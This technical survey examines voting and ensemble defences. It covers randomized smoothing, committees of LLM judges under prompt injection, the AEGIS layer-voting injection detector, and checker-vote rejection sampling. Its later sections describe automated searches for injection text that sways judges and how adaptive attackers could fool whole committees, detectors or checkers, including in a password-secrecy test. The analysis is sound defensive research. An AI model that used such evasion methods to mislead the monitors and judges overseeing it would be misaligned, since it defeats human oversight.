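The method can also reduce clean accuracy. When Fang and colleagues added it to SmoothMix, a stronger way of training smoothed networks, certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 18.6% to 22.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 43.4% to 38.4%.

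### Newer smoothed votes

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add random noise to the network's parameters as well as to the image. Every vote then comes from a slightly different network. They prove a bound on the error rate for new images from the same source, and the bound holds even if an attacker perturbs each image within its own certified radius. If the winner has share $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, they estimate that radius as

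$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}.$$

Vote shares of 99% and 1% give a radius of $1.80\sigma$. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which also allows the network itself to be random, gives $2.33\sigma$ for the same vote. The newer work therefore contributes a guarantee about the whole distribution of images, not a larger radius for each one. Both the error bound and the radius in the theory improve when the network's layers amplify their inputs less. Jin and colleagues designed a training penalty to encourage this, and it modestly increased certified accuracy on four datasets.

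*CEAR* trains five networks with different amounts of noise and combines their probabilities using either a weighted average or a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 1$, the weighted version certified 20% of images at a radius of 1, against 11% for a single smoothed network and 16% for an earlier ensemble. It took about five times as long to run as the single network. However, Fang and colleagues report 22.0% for a single network of the same design at the same noise level, so much of the apparent gain may be due to a weak baseline.

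The best noise level differs from image to image, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a separate estimator to choose it. An attacker could then try to change the chosen level, just as an attacker of a cascade changes which model makes the prediction. The estimator therefore needs its own certified radius.

### Clean accuracy, computation and radius

A large radius requires strong noise, which hides details that the network needs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that ordinary networks perform poorly under such noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images for this reason, but accuracy on ImageNet still fell steeply as the radius grew.

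| Radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Best $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change only 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 values in a full-size ImageNet photograph by about 8 brightness levels each.

Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. They fix the desired radius in advance and start with 100 noisy copies, moving to 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 only while the result remains unclear. They divide the permitted error among these stages to keep the overall confidence the same. Also, if the first five of the ten networks agree on a copy, they skip the other five. Together, these measures made certification on CIFAR-10 between 10 and 67 times faster.

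The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value permits perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 1.75 covers every perturbation in the test. The best ensemble of Horváth and colleagues with $\sigma = 0.5$ certified 25.0% of images at this radius, far below the 75.28% robust accuracy of the leaderboard's best model. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage because the certificate also covers many perturbations that the test forbids. The 25.0% is also a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack, apart from a small risk of sampling error, whereas a stronger attack could still reduce the 75.28%.

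## Tests of voting with language models

Developers often use one language model, called a "judge", to score another model's answer or pick the better of two answers. Since a judge chooses from a few possible verdicts, several judges can vote as image classifiers do.

Attackers have more freedom with language models than with image classifiers. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the text that the model has to judge or process, and can add whole sentences rather than only small perturbations. How well voting protects against this therefore depends mainly on whether the same text misleads most of the judges.

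### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors even when nobody attacks them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of heads then gives

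$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18.$$

With the same average correlation, no number of judges could raise this above 2.6.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error patterns, allowing for some questions being harder than others, and the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or using other established ways of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap.

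Some of the correlation may come from the questions. A third of the questions were among those on which people disagreed most, and the models may share a defensible reading that most people rejected. But $k_{\text{eff}}$ was also only 2.0 on a separate task, choosing the better of two answers.

A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At that rate of agreement, plurality voting favours the correct answer only if fewer than about 53% of the models are wrong, so it has little advantage over majority voting.

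More accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so choosing better models doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

Combining models from different families makes their errors less correlated but does not reliably reduce the number of errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models from five families to judge whether claims were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal features instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families,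 but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The number of shared errors also depends on each model's accuracy, and a model chosen for diversity may be less accurate.

Using probes to read the features, instead of taking the written answers, did not make errors more independent either. The error correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers. Probes had fewer shared errors, 9.1% compared with 13.3%, but only because they were more accurate.

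Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed each model pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives a minimum rate of shared errors, but it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

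### Committees of judges under prompt injection

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, tests committees of judges under attack. The judges are models with different architectures that give their verdicts separately, and the committee takes the majority verdict. If too few members agree, the system can flag the case for human review.

The thesis's two conditions for a reliable vote, independent errors and a fixed majority that withstands the attack, can be combined. Suppose each of seven judges answers correctly under every allowed change on 70% of inputs, and the inputs on which one judge is vulnerable are unrelated to those on which the others are. Then on 87% of inputs at least four judges stay correct under every allowed change, and so does the committee's vote.

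But such a guarantee covers only small changes to a text, and the thesis notes that its prompt injections are larger than that. The evidence for committees as a defence against prompt injection is therefore experimental.

The strongest attack was an automated search that tried up to 1,000 variants of the attacking text on a judge. It counted as a success if it changed the judge's score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The success rate was 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and 42.9% to 72.3% against four others. Combining three filters reduced the rate to 42.1%. Committees of five and seven did better, as the table shows.

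| Judges | Measured attack success | One judge targeted, others fooled 29.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| 7 | 19.3% | 19.9% |

The last column comes from a simple model in which the attack fools its target 73.8% of the time and each other judge 29.5% of the time, with all failures independent. The 29.5% is chosen to match the result for the committee of three, and the model then comes within a point of the other two results. This fit suggests that the committee gains mostly by outvoting one badly fooled member, but it does not prove this, since the measured committee rates have margins of error of five to seven points.

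This agrees with the thesis's explanation that an attack tailored to one model transfers only partly to others. But attacks transferred between the open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so most of the other members would have to be harder to fool than those models. The thesis reports that committees from a single model family gained much less.

An attacker who can see the committee's verdicts could run the same search against the whole committee. If a single text fooled each of the five tested judges as often as a direct attack on that judge does, and the judges failed independently, a majority would be fooled 66% of the time. The true rate might be lower, because one text has to fool several judges, or higher, if the judges share weaknesses. The tested judges were older or small models, and current models may resist these attacks better.

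### Several layers of one model

Another design uses less computation by taking several votes from one model. AEGIS, the detector in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, looks for prompt injections in web pages, emails and other material that a language model reads. At each chosen layer, it measures how far the model's features lie along a direction that separates instructions from ordinary information. In its hard-voting version, a layer votes "attack" if this score passes a threshold, and the system raises an alarm if at least $\Gamma$ layers do.

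For a safe input, each layer has a radius, which is the length of the shortest change in its features that would make it vote "attack". *Beyond Over-Refusal* states that the ensemble's radius is exactly the $\Gamma$-th smallest of these (an order statistic). Suppose three layers have radii of 1, 2 and 5, and two votes raise an alarm ($\Gamma = 2$). The ensemble's radius is then 2, because a shorter change can flip only the first layer and so cannot cause a false alarm.

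The proof shows that the ensemble's radius is *at least* 2, but not that it is exactly 2. In the proposition, the attacker adds the same change to the features at every layer. If the first two layers use perpendicular directions, the shortest change that flips both has length $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.24. The order statistic would be exact if the attacker could choose a separate change for each layer, with the same length limit on each change.

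The guarantee also covers only false alarms. An attacker who wants to hide an injection has to turn "attack" votes into "safe" votes. The same reasoning applies, but with distances measured from the malicious input. If all three layers vote "attack" and two votes are needed, the attacker must flip two layers, so the second-smallest distance is again a lower limit on the change required.

A larger gap is that a defender cannot tell from a radius of 2 in feature space how many words an attacker may change. Replacing one word might move the features by more than 2, while rewriting a whole paragraph might move them by less. A guarantee about text would require a bound on how far each allowed edit can move the features at every layer. Such a bound is very hard to obtain if the attacker can insert whole sentences.

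*Beyond Over-Refusal* also applies Hoeffding's inequality to false alarms, assuming that layers err independently. For three layers that each raise a false alarm on 5% of safe inputs, with two votes needed, the bound is 10%, which is higher than the 5% rate of a single layer. The exact rate under independence is 0.7%. But independence is doubtful because each layer of a language model builds on the output of the layer before it, so errors at nearby layers are likely to be related. The paper acknowledges that its bound may therefore be too optimistic.

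Most of the reported results use a different rule, which adds the layers' standardised scores instead of counting votes. With three layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, AEGIS missed at most 0.21% of injections in each of eight kinds of attack and raised false alarms on 2.9% of safe inputs. The paper's text gives the false-alarm rate as 0.29%, but only 2.9% is consistent with the reported accuracy of about 98.5%. Another detector, InjecGuard, raised slightly fewer false alarms (2.4%) but missed more than three quarters of the injections in three of the eight kinds of attack.

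More layers helped on some models. On Llama3.1-8B, the share of missed injections in one test fell from 22.3% with three layers to 4.4% with five and 3.9% with seven, while false alarms rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. On Llama3-8B, three layers already caught every injection in that test.

The eight attacks used standard settings and did not target AEGIS. AEGIS's training data also included examples from two of them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well AEGIS would withstand an attacker who knows which directions the layers use and searches for text that lowers all their scores together.

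### Many answers from one model

Voters can also be repeated answers from one model, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, 2025) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. They took votes among up to 25 answers, and up to 50 in a smaller trial.

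They altered the problems in three ways. They inserted random punctuation at three levels of intensity, replaced words with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, and put typing errors in the words that mattered most. The Wikipedia misspellings did the most harm.

The table averages the results for five of the models. It leaves out Gemma-3-4B because several of its published figures for 20 answers duplicate those of other models.

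| Answers voting | Original problems | Heavy punctuation | Misspellings | Gap between original and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% | 63.8% | 59.7% | 7.3 points |
| 5 | 74.8% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 78.0% | 74.0% | 69.9% | 8.1 points |
| 20 | 79.7% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 7.9 points |

Voting raised accuracy on misspelled problems by 12 points, but it raised accuracy on the originals by slightly more, so the gap between them did not narrow. Alavi and colleagues write that five to ten answers largely neutralise the effect of added punctuation. Voting over five answers to a heavily punctuated problem was more accurate than taking one answer to the original, but when both versions had the same number of answers, the gap grew from 3.3 to 4.1 points with voting.

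Extra votes cannot correct a mistake if the altered text has made it the model's most common answer, because every vote is based on the same text. In one problem, a woman uses four of her eggs to bake muffins. The misspelled version changed "with four" to "Width four", and the model did not subtract the four eggs.

Such changes can also make a problem ambiguous to people, so part of the gap may not come from a weakness in the models. However, none of the changes were adapted to the vote, and an adaptive attack could widen the gap.

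### Choosing the number of checkers

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use repeated sampling to filter a model's responses. One model drafts a response, and $k$ copies of a checker model each approve or reject it. If at least $h$ approve, the system sends the response. Otherwise it discards the draft and starts again.

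If each checker approves a draft with probability $a$, independently, the draft passes with probability

$$A(a)=\sum_{i=h}^{k}\binom{k}{i}a^i(1-a)^{k-i}.$$

Let $b$ be the share of drafts that are bad, and let $a_b$ and $a_g$ be the approval rates of bad and good drafts. The share of bad responses among those sent is then

$$\frac{b\,A(a_b)}{b\,A(a_b)+(1-b)\,A(a_g)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that a draft passes. If a check takes $c$ times as much compute as a draft, the average compute per sent response, in units of one draft, is $1+kc$ divided by that probability. A defender can calculate the failure rate and average compute for many combinations of $k$ and $h$, and choose the one that meets the target failure rate with the least compute.

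In the first of two tests, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the model gave a wrong final answer 62% of the time. Checkers approved 20.6% of wrong answers and 72.9% of right ones. The formula predicts that reducing failures to one in a trillion would take only 50 times as much compute as an unchecked response.

The independence assumption is partly justified. Once a draft is fixed, each checker makes fresh random choices, so the checkers' votes on that draft are independent, like the votes of noisy copies in randomised smoothing. But most checkers may accept a convincing bad draft, while almost none accept an obviously bad one, so the checkers' errors are correlated when all drafts are considered together. Liu's model of repeated answers has the same structure.

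Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate that gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. The predicted cost of reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion rose from 50 to 109 times the cost of an unchecked response. In their second test, where a customer-service model had to keep a password secret, it rose from 41 to 160 times.

They then ran the system with six checkers until it had sent 1,000 responses in each test.

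| Test | First estimate | Second estimate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the formula produces the first estimates only with a threshold of three. With four, it would predict 3.7% and 0.35%. The 42% pass rate for mathematics drafts is also much closer to the prediction for three approvals (43%) than for four (31%).

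The agreement is good at these failure rates, but it does not justify predicting a failure rate of one in a trillion. Suppose that 1% of drafts are bad in a way the checkers cannot detect, so the checkers approve these drafts as often as good ones. At least 1% of the sent responses will then be bad, however many checkers vote. The estimate for the password test used 50 sampled drafts, and a sample that size would contain no such drafts 61% of the time. Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially with cost only if the response with the highest approval rate is safe, and they acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible responses is so large.

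An attacker may be able to break that condition. In the password test, each checker read the attacker's message as well as the model's response, so an attacker could try to mislead the model and its checkers with the same message. The researchers tested only one fixed message, chosen because it sometimes made the unchecked model reveal the password. An adaptive attacker would look for a message that also makes the checkers more likely to approve the response.
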